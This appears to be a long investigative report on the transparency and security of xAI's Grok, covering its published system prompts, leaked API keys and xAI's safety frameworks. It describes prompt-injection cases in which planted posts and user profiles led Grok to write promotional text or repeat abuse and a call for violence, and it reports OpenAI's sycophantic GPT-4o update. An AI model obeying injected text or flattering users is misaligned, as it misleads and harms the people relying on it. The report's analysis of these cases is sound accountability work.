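Incomplete publication can mislead readers. On July 10, Willison wrote in an entry in his *13 posts tagged “xai”* that his best guess was that the published lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims were "the root of the problem". Two days later, xAI blamed a different set of instructions. The published lines may or may not have contributed, but Willison didn't know he had seen only part of the prompt.

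Willison concluded that xAI's manual process was "clearly not adequate for the job" and proposed that the repository update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. This is a good idea and would take little work. In May, automatic updates would have published the South Africa instruction within minutes, and xAI's own staff might also have noticed it there.

Automatically publishing the bot's template might not have exposed the problem in July, however. According to xAI, the retired lines came from code that ran before the text reached the model. The published template would have been harmless, while the bot received eleven instructions that weren't in it. To reveal them, xAI would have had to publish the text after its software assembled it.

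The other way to check a live prompt is to ask the chatbot for it. This worked in February, but it can be unreliable. In July 2025 an anonymous user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, a version of Grok that cost $300 a month, refused to reveal its prompt. Babuschkin had said in February, in a post he had since deleted, that xAI did not protect its prompts, so the refusal looked like a retreat from that position. Then another user suggested that the website was failing to display text containing certain formatting tags. Willison added that Heavy might have been finding the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a search and repeating that, and he concluded that it was impossible to tell.

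### Gaps in the template

Even an up-to-date template for the chat assistant doesn't show exactly what text the model receives, because it has on-off conditions for features such as search and memory. Each condition doubles the number of possible prompts, so ten would allow 1,024 versions. This is manageable because readers can see the text attached to each condition, though they can't see which conditions apply to a given user.

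Placeholders that the software fills with free text are a bigger weakness. If a template has a placeholder for extra instructions, the public file looks the same whether the software inserts nothing or an order to discuss South Africa. Someone who can change the inserted text doesn't need to edit the template, so the repository will have no commit to inspect.

Some of the inserted text comes from users. In December 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. An attacker could use this to write a post that made Grok give false information only to certain users, such as those in the United States. Rehberger had reported this and other problems to xAI and answered its questions for several weeks, but the company closed all the reports as "informational".

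### Posts, search results and profiles

The model also reads posts and search results, which xAI does not write and could not publish in advance. In February 2025, Fabian Stelzer showed how a stranger could exploit this in Grok 3 without any change to xAI's own instructions. He made up a nonsense word and posted it on X next to an instruction in disguised lettering. Anyone who then used the word in a question to Grok got a haiku praising an AI service called Glif, because Grok had searched X for the word, found the post and followed the instruction.

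In August 2026, a much nastier version of this weakness appeared when users found they could put abusive text about Musk in their X profiles and get the @grok bot to repeat it in public. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026) reports that the posts, which included a baseless accusation and a call for violence, appeared on Tuesday, August 11. The explanation in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) comes from Grok itself, so it deserves the same caution as Grok's earlier accounts of its own behavior.

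The description is at least plausible, although these users deliberately and openly asked for the text. Either way, the words came from profiles, and nobody at xAI had to write or approve them. Rehberger had shown 20 months earlier that profile information could reach the model. Nothing published shows whether the bot received the profiles in its prompt or looked them up.

An up-to-date prompt would at least have shown readers whether xAI had told the bot to treat profiles as untrusted text and not to repeat accusations or threats from them. But the public copy was almost nine months old by then, so it was little help even with that.

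### Other prompts, filters and training

xAI runs more prompts than it has published. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes instructions that were readable through Grok's own website, including those for a romantic anime character, a therapist and a conspiracy theorist with orders to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. The Future of Life Institute's November list of what was in the repository does not include any personas. Journalists learned about these through a leak, after xAI had promised to publish its prompts.

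Software outside the system prompt can also affect how Grok handles a request. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes a new input filter, a separate model that screens what users send. If such a filter blocks a question, outsiders won't find the reason in the system prompt. xAI tested Grok 4.1 with its "production system prompt", so the safety results in the card also depend on text that xAI can later change.

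xAI does deserve credit for publishing its API prefixes. OpenAI had a similar hidden text for GPT-5, which Willison detected in August 2025 by asking the model for the date. GPT-5 gave the right one, although he had not supplied it. When he added his own instruction to speak French, it gave the date in French, so his instruction had not replaced the hidden one. In Willison's *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, he writes that he would be much more comfortable with such a prompt if he knew exactly what was in it.

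Training is the hardest influence to detect from outside. It may explain why Grok's answers about Musk and Trump were still softened in the April 2025 tests, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder reported that Grok had also become more cautious about climate change and Trump's approach to democracy, and suspected that xAI was fine-tuning the model or adjusting the probabilities of particular answers. When someone asked for openness about such methods as well, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

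Outsiders had only xAI's word that the prompt was unchanged, because the repository did not open until the following month. If a repository had let them confirm that the prompt was the same before and after, they would have known to look at the model, the search results or a filter.

Published prompts helped in this way in July, when Grok 4 was searching for Musk's opinions. The Decoder found that it did so when asked about abortion and the First Amendment, but not when asked about the best type of mango. Grok 4's official prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk, which suggested that the searches came from the way the model reasoned. xAI then confirmed this.

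### Why xAI dropped off the list

When xAI opened the repository, *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* named xAI and Anthropic as two of the only major AI companies to make their system prompts public. The Future of Life Institute found the same in November 2025, recording no transparency on system prompts at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Some of these companies release their models' weights, which lets anyone running the models choose the system prompt. But as the Institute had noted that summer, this does not reveal the system prompts Meta or DeepSeek uses on its own service.

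On April 18, 2026, Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the prompts behind its public chatbots. He didn't mention xAI, though he had examined its repository closely in 2025 and is unlikely to have forgotten it.

Both assessments were reasonable when published, and they probably differ because xAI did not keep its prompt files up to date. When the institute wrote, xAI had promised regular updates and had made one that month. By the time Willison wrote, the latest files were exactly five months old and xAI had newer models.

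| | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Regular publication since | May 2025 | August 2024 |
| Format | Templates on GitHub with a full history | A web page with dated prompts for each model |
| Prompts for the API | Prefixes published | Not covered |
| Known omissions | Persona prompts | Descriptions of the chatbot's tools |
| Latest chat prompt known in mid-August 2026 | Update of November 18, 2025 | Claude Opus 5 |

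xAI chose the better format. Anthropic's page has no built-in way to compare versions, so Willison had an AI coding tool split it into files and give them invented commit dates that matched the dates of publication. Willison (2026), in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, describes the result, which readers can now search much like xAI's repository. But an inconvenient page that a company keeps current is more useful than a convenient repository that it doesn't.

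Anthropic's disclosure is also incomplete. Its page leaves out the descriptions of the tools that Claude can use, which Willison considers arguably more important for anyone who wants to get the most out of the product. He got a list of 23 tools by asking Claude. Anthropic has a better record of updating its prompts, but outsiders still have to trust that the published text is the live one, because nothing on the page proves it.

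Willison's remark applied only to chat systems. The prompts for OpenAI's Codex coding tool are public, and in July 2026 xAI released all the code for its own coding tool, Grok Build, including its prompts. The release came just after users discovered that the tool could upload entire folders from their computers to xAI, and it was the second time in 14 months that xAI had published prompts in response to a scandal. xAI published the code as a single commit, so readers could not see how it had developed.

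### What would count as proof

Grok Build's release solves part of the problem. The program runs on the user's own computer, so a careful user can build it from the published code and know which instructions it sends, though xAI's servers could still add more. The @grok bot runs entirely on company servers, so outsiders need some other kind of evidence of which instructions it uses.

A signed deployment record would be a good start. Each time a prompt went live, xAI's system would publish a fingerprint of the text, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, along with the time and a digital signature. If xAI had a good reason to keep some wording secret, perhaps because it revealed how to get around a safeguard, it could publish the text a month later. Anyone could then check the text against the published fingerprint.

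The records would need to go into a log that xAI could add to but not rewrite undetected. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) tests this approach on language models' requests to use software tools. A request runs only after the system has checked it against a policy, signed it and logged it. The log combines the fingerprints of its entries into one, so anyone who had saved an earlier combined fingerprint could detect a change to an old entry. If Grok's servers had refused any prompt without a log entry, whoever made the May edit would have had to leave a public record or defeat the log too.

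*AEX* (2026) proposes signed statements that tie a model's answer to the request that produced it, which would reveal tampering by an intermediary company. The signatures would not prove the absence of hidden prompts, a limit stated explicitly in the paper. If the signer is dishonest, the signature shows only who made the statement. Signed statements from xAI would still be an improvement, because the company could not later deny having made them.

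Stronger proof would have to come from hardware. *AI Identity* (2026) describes remote attestation, in which a protected area of a chip produces cryptographic evidence that it is running specific, unmodified code. xAI would publish the code that assembles Grok's prompts, and outsiders would compute its fingerprint and compare it with the chip's evidence to confirm that the same code was running. If the eleven retired lines had been in that code, readers could have found them. If the code loaded them from a separate file, the evidence would have to cover that file too. xAI has not announced anything like this for Grok, and attestation would not stop the bot from reading an abusive profile.

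An outside auditor could do much of this sooner and with less engineering by comparing a random sample of finished prompts from xAI's logs with the public files. If 1% of requests contained unpublished instructions, a sample of 500 would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one such request. Finished prompts contain users' posts and personal details, so the auditor would need to sign a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could also ask about filters and recent training, which no prompt repository covers.

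Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's AI Code of Practice agree to include the system prompt in a report on each model. Regulators can compare that copy with later versions, but it would not have shown them an edit made on another day, such as the 3:15 a.m. change to Grok's prompt.

Outsiders can run a rougher check without xAI's help. Every week, they could put the same few hundred questions to the live bot and to the API with the published prompt. If the two sets of answers suddenly differed, reporters could ask xAI to explain why. The difference alone would not reveal its cause, since the bot also reads posts and may run a different model.

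## How xAI's failures compare with those of other organisations

xAI had two leaked keys and three bad prompt changes in one year. Whether it was unusually careless depends on how often other organizations make the same mistakes and how they deal with them. There are decent figures for leaked keys, but for changes to live models there are only the cases that companies have chosen to write up.

### How common leaked keys are

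GitGuardian, whose scanner flagged both xAI keys, counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than the year before (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). About 1.28 million of them, or 4.5%, were for AI services, an increase of 81%. These included 113,000 keys for the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

GitGuardian sells tools for finding secrets, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but other counts are large too. GitHub, which also sells secret scanning, found 39 million leaks in 2024 to GitGuardian's 21 million, presumably because their methods differ. *How Bad Can It Git?* (2019), an academic study limited to private key files and the keys of 11 platforms, still found thousands of new secrets a day.

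Leaked keys also tend to keep working. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. Leon's *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked* tracked 10,000 working secrets on GitHub for 31 days each in autumn 2023, and 74% still worked at the end. Most owners who revoked a key did so within three days. More than half of the keys that disappeared from GitHub still worked. (Like GitGuardian, Leon's company, Truffle Security, makes a scanner.) Verizon's 2025 data breach report, which GitGuardian summarizes, gives a median of 94 days to fix a secret leaked on GitHub, based on only 141 cases.

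By these standards, it was not unusual for xAI's first leaked key to stay live for two months. But other AI companies are a fairer comparison, because many of the people who leak keys on GitHub are probably working alone on small projects, with no security team and keys that give access to very little.

### Wiz's search of leading AI companies

The *Exposure Report* by the cloud security firm Wiz examined the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. It excluded the few without a presence on GitHub and found verified leaks of secrets at 65% of the rest.

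They searched much more thoroughly than an ordinary scanner does, reading full commit histories, logs, short code snippets and copies of repositories that their owners had deleted. They also looked for employees' personal repositories by checking who followed a company's account, who had contributed code to it, and whose username included the company's name. One company with a leak had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub.

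The result makes a leak look normal for an AI company, but it is not an annual rate, because a search of full histories finds old mistakes as well as new ones. It also counts a company as having leaked whether the key opened a trial account or the company's most valuable models. Wiz sells security products and had said in advance that it expected every AI company with a large enough GitHub footprint to have exposed secrets, though it reported that this prediction failed. The published account doesn't mention xAI.

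Almost half of Wiz's leak reports either failed to reach the company or got no answer, though Wiz gives no exact count of the companies that replied. LangChain and ElevenLabs, two of the companies it names, fixed their leaks promptly. xAI's handling of GitGuardian's report was irritating, but it did better than many of its peers because it answered and revoked the key within a day.

One of Wiz's cases, at a company it did not have permission to name, was probably more serious than either xAI leak. The company's token for Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share models, gave access to about 1,000 private models. Other keys belonging to the company's employees exposed training data for many of its models. A Hugging Face token that can read a private model can normally download its files, so a thief might have taken the weights. The xAI keys are only known to have allowed queries.

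### The CISA contractor's repository

In May 2026, an even worse leak became public at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises the rest of the US government and industry on preventing such leaks. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a contractor had been keeping the agency's passwords and keys in a public GitHub repository named "Private-CISA".

The repository dated from November 13, 2025, and held 844 megabytes of material, according to GitGuardian's *How We Got a CISA GitHub Leak Taken Down in 26 Hours*. A file of "important" tokens contained administrator credentials for three accounts on AWS GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud reserved for sensitive US government work. Another file listed plain-text passwords for dozens of internal systems. The repository also held backups, build logs and internal documentation. Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at GitGuardian,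 at first thought it was a hoax.

The contractor worked for Nightwing, a company in Virginia. Philippe Caturegli, who had examined both xAI keys, suspected that the contractor was using GitHub to copy files between a work laptop and a home computer. CISA later said the contractor was using it to build cloud infrastructure independently. The contractor had deliberately switched off GitHub's protection against publishing secrets. Brian Krebs, who runs KrebsOnSecurity, wrote in the comments under his article that the repository included the contractor's certificates from a dozen security courses, so lack of training wasn't the problem.

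As at xAI, the first warnings went to the person who had made the commits and got no response. GitGuardian's system had sent nine automated emails by May 13. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) later quoted Valadon's criticism of the unanswered emails and reported that CISA had ignored them, but by GitGuardian's own account they went to the contractor.

On May 14, Valadon's team reported the leak through CERT/CC, a center that handles reports of software flaws, and received only an automatic acknowledgment. The next day, with a weekend coming, they asked Krebs and other contacts for help and reached CISA directly. The repository went offline that evening. (GitGuardian's headline figure of 26 hours seems to ignore time zones, since the times it gives are nearly 32 hours apart.)

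CISA then took much longer to revoke the keys, and the AWS credentials worked for another 48 hours. In *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live*, Ayrey describes testing a different key on May 20 and finding it still worked. Anyone holding it could read all the code in one of CISA's GitHub organizations and change the settings of its repositories. Ayrey reported it through Krebs, and it had stopped working by the next day. On May 22, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that CISA was still replacing other credentials.

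| | xAI, first key | xAI, second key | CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Queries to at least 60 models | Queries to at least 52 models | Administrator rights on three GovCloud accounts, and passwords for dozens of systems |
| Time in public | About two months | Probably about a day | Six months, though some of the worst secrets may date only from late April |
| From direct notice to revocation | 15 to 18 hours | Unknown | Over 48 hours for the AWS keys, and about five days for the GitHub key |
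| Public explanation | None | None | A post-mortem after eight weeks |

CISA's leak was much more dangerous. Caturegli pointed out that an intruder could have hidden malicious code in the packages the agency uses to build its software, and so spread it to everything built afterwards. The credentials in the repository made that attack realistic, whereas a similar claim about the first xAI key had little evidence to support it.

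xAI was faster once someone had told it directly, but it also had an easier job. It had to disable one key that it had issued itself. Ayrey counted more than ten different replacement procedures at CISA, involving at least six suppliers. A credential may be written into many programs, and revoking it before changing all of them can break whatever depends on it.

CISA was far more open than xAI. In a post-mortem that MeriTalk's *CISA Details Lessons Learned From GitHub Credentials Leak* dates to July 9, the agency admitted that it had no plan for an incident involving GitHub and had to write one during the emergency, and that outsiders couldn't easily tell where to report a leak. CISA said it had replaced every credential in the environments that the contractor administered, including those that had not leaked, and had restricted uploads to public repositories. xAI has not said whether it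 took comparable steps after its leaks.

CISA said its logs showed that nobody had used the leaked credentials outside its environments. Caturegli and Ayrey had both tested leaked keys, so CISA presumably meant that it had found no sign of an attacker. Still, xAI has not published even that much about either of its keys. CISA was under more pressure to explain itself, because members of both houses of Congress had written to its acting director the day after the story appeared.

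### OpenAI's flattering update

Nobody counts bad changes to live AI models the way GitGuardian counts leaked secrets. The best-documented case from the same period is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and, more seriously, encouraged their doubts and anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces ChatGPT's sycophancy to training. During one stage, a model's answers receive scores, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what scores well. OpenAI had added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users often prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new score probably weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment and thought several other changes might have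 contributed, although each had looked beneficial when tested separately.

OpenAI had reviewed the update before releasing it. The new model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery that could confirm their impression. It released the update anyway and later called this "the wrong call".

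OpenAI began rolling out the faulty version on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was live for about three days before the first fix and about five days in total. xAI stopped its bad replies faster, within a day in May 2025 and within 16 hours in July.

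xAI was not necessarily better at spotting trouble, since a bot that praises Hitler in public is much easier to notice than one that is a bit too nice in private. xAI could also stop its bot by switching it off or editing its prompt, while OpenAI had to replace a model in use around the world. Urgent repairs like the Sunday-night prompt edit justify emergency access to a live prompt.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said little more than that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" but compared the longer review, published on May 2, to a good outage post-mortem. The review explains which checks OpenAI ran, what they showed, and why the company overruled the people who had doubts.

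xAI's May statement contains nothing like that. Its July apology is much better and in one respect more precise than OpenAI's review, because it quotes the lines that xAI blamed, whereas OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave to its different scores. But xAI has never said what tests the July update passed, or whether anyone at the company had reservations about it.

### A prompt line at Anthropic

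Anthropic had a failure more similar to xAI's. On April 16, 2026, it added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to make the model less wordy. The line limited text between tool uses to 25 words and most final answers to 100. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that broader tests later showed a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

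This was the last of three faults that affected different users at different times. Anthropic had been investigating complaints since early March, but at first it couldn't reproduce the problems or easily tell them from the usual variation in feedback. It now requires every system prompt change to pass a broad set of model-specific tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both approved the changes that went wrong, and their tests had failed to catch the effects. xAI's July failure looks similar, except that the results were more offensive. The May edit is less comparable, because xAI said someone had bypassed its review entirely. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave such an explanation.

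### What a single leak can reveal

Critics drew broad conclusions from the leaks at both xAI and CISA. Caturegli blamed xAI's security culture, and Representative Bennie Thompson worried about a "diminished security culture" at CISA, which had lost about a third of its workforce. They may be right, but a leak is good evidence of carelessness only if careful organizations seldom have leaks.

A leaked key is weak evidence that a company is careless if careful companies often leak keys too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 AI companies, half of them careful and half careless. In a year, 60% of the careful ones and 80% of the careless ones leak a key, which is 30 careful companies and 40 careless ones. If all you know about a company is that it leaked a key, the chance that it is careless rises only from 50% to 57%.

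Now suppose the key still works two months later. Say this happens at 10% of the careful companies with a leak and 40% of the careless ones. That leaves 3 careful companies and 16 careless ones, so there is an 84% chance that the company is careless.

A second leak can also help distinguish careless companies from careful ones, but only if careful companies learn from the first. Suppose careful companies search for similar keys after a leak and cut their chance of another in the following year to 30%, while the chance for careless companies stays at 80%.

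| What is known (invented numbers) | Careful companies | Careless companies | Chance of carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| One leak | 30 | 40 | 57% |
| One leak, with the key still live after two months | 3 | 16 | 84% |
| One leak, then another the following year | 9 | 32 | 78% |

If careful companies learn nothing and stay at 60%, the last figure falls to 64%. It also falls to 64% if 30% of careful companies leave a leaked key live for two months. In Leon's and Verizon's data, slow revocation is common among people who leak keys in general, but no one has published a rate for well-run AI companies.

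xAI revoked its first leaked key within a day of GitGuardian's report, so the two-month delay is stronger evidence of weak monitoring and long-lived keys than of a slow response. The second leak came from a DOGE employee, so it is better evidence of how xAI handed out access than of how careful its own staff were.

The same reasoning applies to prompts, although even rough figures aren't available. Most developers probably release a bad change now and then. A second unapproved edit, less than three months after the first embarrassed the company, is more unusual.

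### Why outsiders hear more about xAI

The public record is also a biased sample. GitGuardian sent 2.5 million alert emails in 2025, and hardly any of those leaks became news. Nobody at GitGuardian followed up its first xAI alert until Caturegli posted about the key. KrebsOnSecurity's archive page on GitGuardian lists stories about three leaks, two of them at xAI. The second xAI leak involved a DOGE employee, which made it interesting to people unfamiliar with API keys. A similar mistake at an obscure startup would probably have led to an unanswered email and no news coverage.

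Close attention can make an average company look terrible. For example, if two companies had the same number of leaks, but outsiders found 80% of one's and 10% of the other's, the first would seem to have eight times as many.

Grok's prompt failures are also unusually visible, because the @grok bot posts its answers on X. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the update that made it flatter users, but outsiders could see only the conversations people chose to share.

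Companies can keep many failures private. Valadon wrote on GitGuardian's blog that most organizations "bury this kind of incident". When GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organizations about leaked keys that could compromise their websites, fewer than 10% replied. OpenAI and Anthropic published their reviews after users had already complained. If an engineer at either company had made an unauthorized prompt edit and a colleague had reversed it ten minutes later, outsiders would probably never have known.

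xAI's five known failures are also a minimum. Outsiders discovered both leaked keys, and users noticed all three prompt failures on their own. xAI may well have had other incidents that it caught in time or that nobody recognized.

These biases make it risky to rank companies by their number of known incidents, but they don't make those incidents less serious. Reporters' interest in Musk can explain why a leaked xAI key became news, but it doesn't explain why the key gave access to 60 models.

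## xAI's growth, its written security commitments and its government customers

xAI turned two in March 2025, the month its first key appeared on GitHub, and it was growing very fast. That is an obvious explanation for the year's failures. It fits some of them much better than others, and it doesn't explain why the security policies xAI has published since then have no rule on who may change Grok's prompt.

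### More chips, more models and a changing staff

SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), an amended prospectus for its initial public offering, has the best figures on growth. They cover the company's AI segment, which apparently includes X as well as xAI.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending on AI | $0.46 billion | $5.6 billion | $12.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
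| Power draw of AI computers at end of period | 0 | 0.3 gigawatts | 0.8 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt |

Capital spending rose more than 27-fold in two years. SiliconANGLE reported that in the second quarter of 2026, computing capacity reached 1.4 gigawatts and the segment's revenue rose 247% to $2.56 billion. Of that revenue, $1.6 billion came from cloud services agreements, probably rentals of computing power, so revenue is a poor measure of how busy the Grok teams were.

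xAI also released new models quickly: Grok 3 in February 2025, Grok 4 in July, the programming model Grok Code Fast 1 in August and Grok 4.1 in November. Grok 4.5 followed in July 2026, and xAI was selling Grok 4.6 by mid-August. Fortune (2025) reported on July 17 that xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report, and xAI did not publish its first model card, a summary of a model's test results, until August 2025.

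There is no reliable total for xAI's staff in 2025, and no count of its security staff seems to be public. Its largest team was the annotators, who label and explain data for training Grok. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff* reports that during the September 2025 layoffs, the annotators' main Slack channel fell from more than 1,500 members to just over 1,000 in a few hours.

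By February 11, 2026, half of xAI's founding team had left, including Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety (Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*). Wayt, in *The SpaceXAI Exodus*, later counted more than 50 researchers and engineers who had left since SpaceX bought the company in February. By then every co-founder except Musk had gone, including Igor Babuschkin, who had given xAI's account of the February 2025 prompt change. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Musk was hiring aggressively and reviewing rejected applications for promising candidates.

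Most of these people left after the five incidents, so their departures can't have caused the incidents. The turnover still makes access harder to control now, because someone has to cancel the credentials of everyone who leaves and train their replacements.

### How growth could cause failures like these

A new engineer usually needs access to real systems within days but takes months to learn which changes need a second opinion. If a company doubles its staff in a year and nobody leaves, half of the people there at the end have less than a year's experience of it. If a fifth of the original staff also leave, the share rises to 60%. (These are invented rates, since xAI's real ones are unknown.)

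Technical controls can lag in the same way. When ten people run a service, the simplest setup is to let all of them edit everything. Companies tend to keep that setup long after they have hired hundreds more people, because replacing it takes work and nothing has gone wrong yet.

The best evidence that this happened at xAI is Babuschkin's remark that the employee behind the February edit hadn't yet fully absorbed the company's culture, which fits the argument almost exactly. But he didn't say when the employee had joined, and his account came from a company under criticism. A reviewer had also missed the line, and nobody has said how long that reviewer had worked there.

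The first leaked key also offers some support. A young company can easily forget to publish a security.txt file, and xAI acquired X on March 28, 2025, while the key was public, so GitGuardian had to sort through two companies' contact pages. But the search for a contact accounted for only a few hours of the two months the key was exposed.

Few facts are available to test the argument against the other failures. It is not known how long the person who made the May edit had worked at xAI, or how long the employee who leaked the first key had been there. Marko Elez, who leaked the second, was working for DOGE. The faulty July update went live two days before Grok 4 launched, so the engineers may well have been in a hurry, but xAI has not said so.

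### Slower organizations fail too

Growth can't be a necessary cause, because organizations that aren't growing make the same mistakes. CISA, for example, had been shrinking when its contractor's much worse leak became public.

Despite that example, growth could still have made a failure at xAI more likely. Shrinking could do the same by removing the people who know how things work. A proper test would compare failures per employee at companies growing at different speeds. No such comparison is available, and it would be hard to make while companies keep most of their failures private.

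xAI's spending is a better reason to doubt that growth excuses the lapses. Its part of SpaceX spent about $35 million a day on equipment and construction in 2025. Setting an expiry date on an employee's key costs almost nothing, and requiring a second approval for prompt edits takes only modest engineering work. Growth may explain why nobody had added these controls by February, but it is a poor excuse for lacking them in May, after the company had seen what one unapproved line in a prompt could do.

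Management priorities may matter more than growth. Musk told staff in February 2026 that "what matters is velocity and acceleration," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). He was reorganizing xAI into four areas: Grok's chat and voice product, coding, video, and software run by AI agents. None of the four is a security group, though security staff may work outside them. Musk made the remark a year after the first prompt incident, so it is only indirect evidence of how xAI worked in 2025.

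### What xAI has put in writing

xAI (2025) published a draft risk management framework on February 20, three days before users noticed the first unapproved prompt change. It planned to release an update "within three months", which anyone could check. The update took six.

xAI (2025) released the first finished version on August 20. At the end of December, xAI (2025) replaced it with a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework" written to comply with SB 53, California's new law on advanced AI, which took effect two days later. xAI (2026) then issued a new version that uses the terminology of the EU's code of practice for AI models.

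| | August 20, 2025 | December 30, 2025 | June 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats covered by security | Theft by "a motivated non-state actor" | Same | Adds "insider threats" and "state-sponsored actors" |
| Access | Some functions only for trusted parties | Adds "role-based access controls" and encrypted weights | Adds "least-privilege principles" and regular reviews |
| Use of system prompts | To enforce refusals of harmful requests | Same | Same |
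| Who may change a prompt | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Employees' API keys | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| After a serious incident | xAI "may perform a post-mortem" | Same | Same, but xAI will investigate causes and send authorities any report the law requires |

The June version is an improvement on paper. It is the first to name insiders as a threat, and it includes a passage on least privilege, a principle that an xAI employee's key probably violated in 2025, since its owner is unlikely to have needed all 60 models. However, that passage is mainly about protecting personal data and users' content, and xAI does not say whether it also covers employees' access to unreleased models.

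All three versions of xAI's policy list system prompts among the safeguards that make Grok refuse dangerous requests, so it is odd that the policy has no rule for changing them. An employee who can edit the prompt without anyone else's involvement can weaken one of those safeguards. Others, such as training and filters, would remain, but a policy that depends on the prompt should cover changes to it.

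### Which commitments can outsiders check?

Two numerical limits in the August and December versions were the easiest commitments to check. Before releasing a model, xAI would make sure that the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The model also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers when asked neutrally with its answers under pressure to lie.

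Both limits have weaknesses. The critical essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk", meaning the danger that a powerful model pursues harmful aims of its own. xAI and a partner wrote the restricted questions for internal use, so outsiders have to trust the score xAI reports. Even so, outsiders can check a company's conduct against its published rules. In *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, Drew writes that company documents showed xAI violated the August policy almost immediately, when it released Grok Code Fast 1.

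The June 2026 version contains neither limit. xAI now promises to use tests and expert opinion to judge whether risks are "acceptable". This may be more sensible than relying on one score, but it is much harder for an outsider to dispute.

California's law requires a company to review its framework every year and to publish any material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days (National Law Review). xAI's June version differs a great deal from December's, but it doesn't include a list of changes or a reason for removing the limits. xAI may have published its reasons separately.

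In the June version, xAI says it based its security on NIST 800-171, a set of US government requirements for contractors that handle sensitive information. The requirements include reviewing, approving and logging changes to systems. xAI also cites SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. Business customers can usually read the auditor's report after signing a confidentiality agreement, but the public can't, so it doesn't know whether the auditor looked at the system that runs the @grok bot.

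Outsiders have only xAI's statements as evidence for the rest, which includes the encryption, the role-based access and the audits that the December version assigned to "risk owners", the employees responsible for particular risks.

There is also no public evidence that xAI built the extra checks it promised in May 2025 to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. None of the frameworks mentions them. The promised monitoring team is only slightly better documented. xAI describes real-time monitoring and alerts about posts on X, but not staff watching around the clock.

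New reporting duties would probably not have forced xAI to explain the incidents of 2025. California now has a system for reporting critical safety incidents, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, but the law is aimed at catastrophic risks. The definition xAI quotes from it requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A leaked key or a day of offensive replies would almost certainly not meet that threshold.

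### What SpaceX told investors

Companies selling shares list a wide range of possible problems, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so most of this language is weak evidence that any of them has happened. SpaceX also states that its risk section should not be read as indicating whether particular problems have occurred.

Several of SpaceX's warnings fit the 2025 incidents well. SpaceX writes that the "prompts" its AI relies on may be flawed in ways that are hard to detect. It also lists human error, insiders and "credential harvesting" among the ways outsiders might get into its systems or data. But almost any AI company could truthfully give the same warnings, even one that had never leaked a key.

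SpaceX does acknowledge that security incidents have disrupted its work, but it doesn't name any or say which business they affected. It says that regulators have investigated claims about its AI's output and that people have sued over them. It also admits that the tight labor market has hurt recruitment, particularly in AI, and warns that "continued turnover" could cause further problems. It says only that Grok has "been alleged" to be susceptible to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model by planting bad data.

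The prospectus's passages on AI output and computer security don't mention the leaked keys, the unauthorized prompt changes or the July update. A prospectus has to disclose what would matter to investors, and these incidents may not have met that standard for a company with revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025, so their absence doesn't mean that SpaceX hid them.

The warnings about offensive output are also hard to interpret because some of that output is intentional. SpaceX sells modes such as "Unhinged" voice, which it describes as harsher than its standard products, and says they increase the risk of abusive or harmful content. An investor reading that would not learn that a software fault had also caused Grok to insult people.

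### The Pentagon agreement

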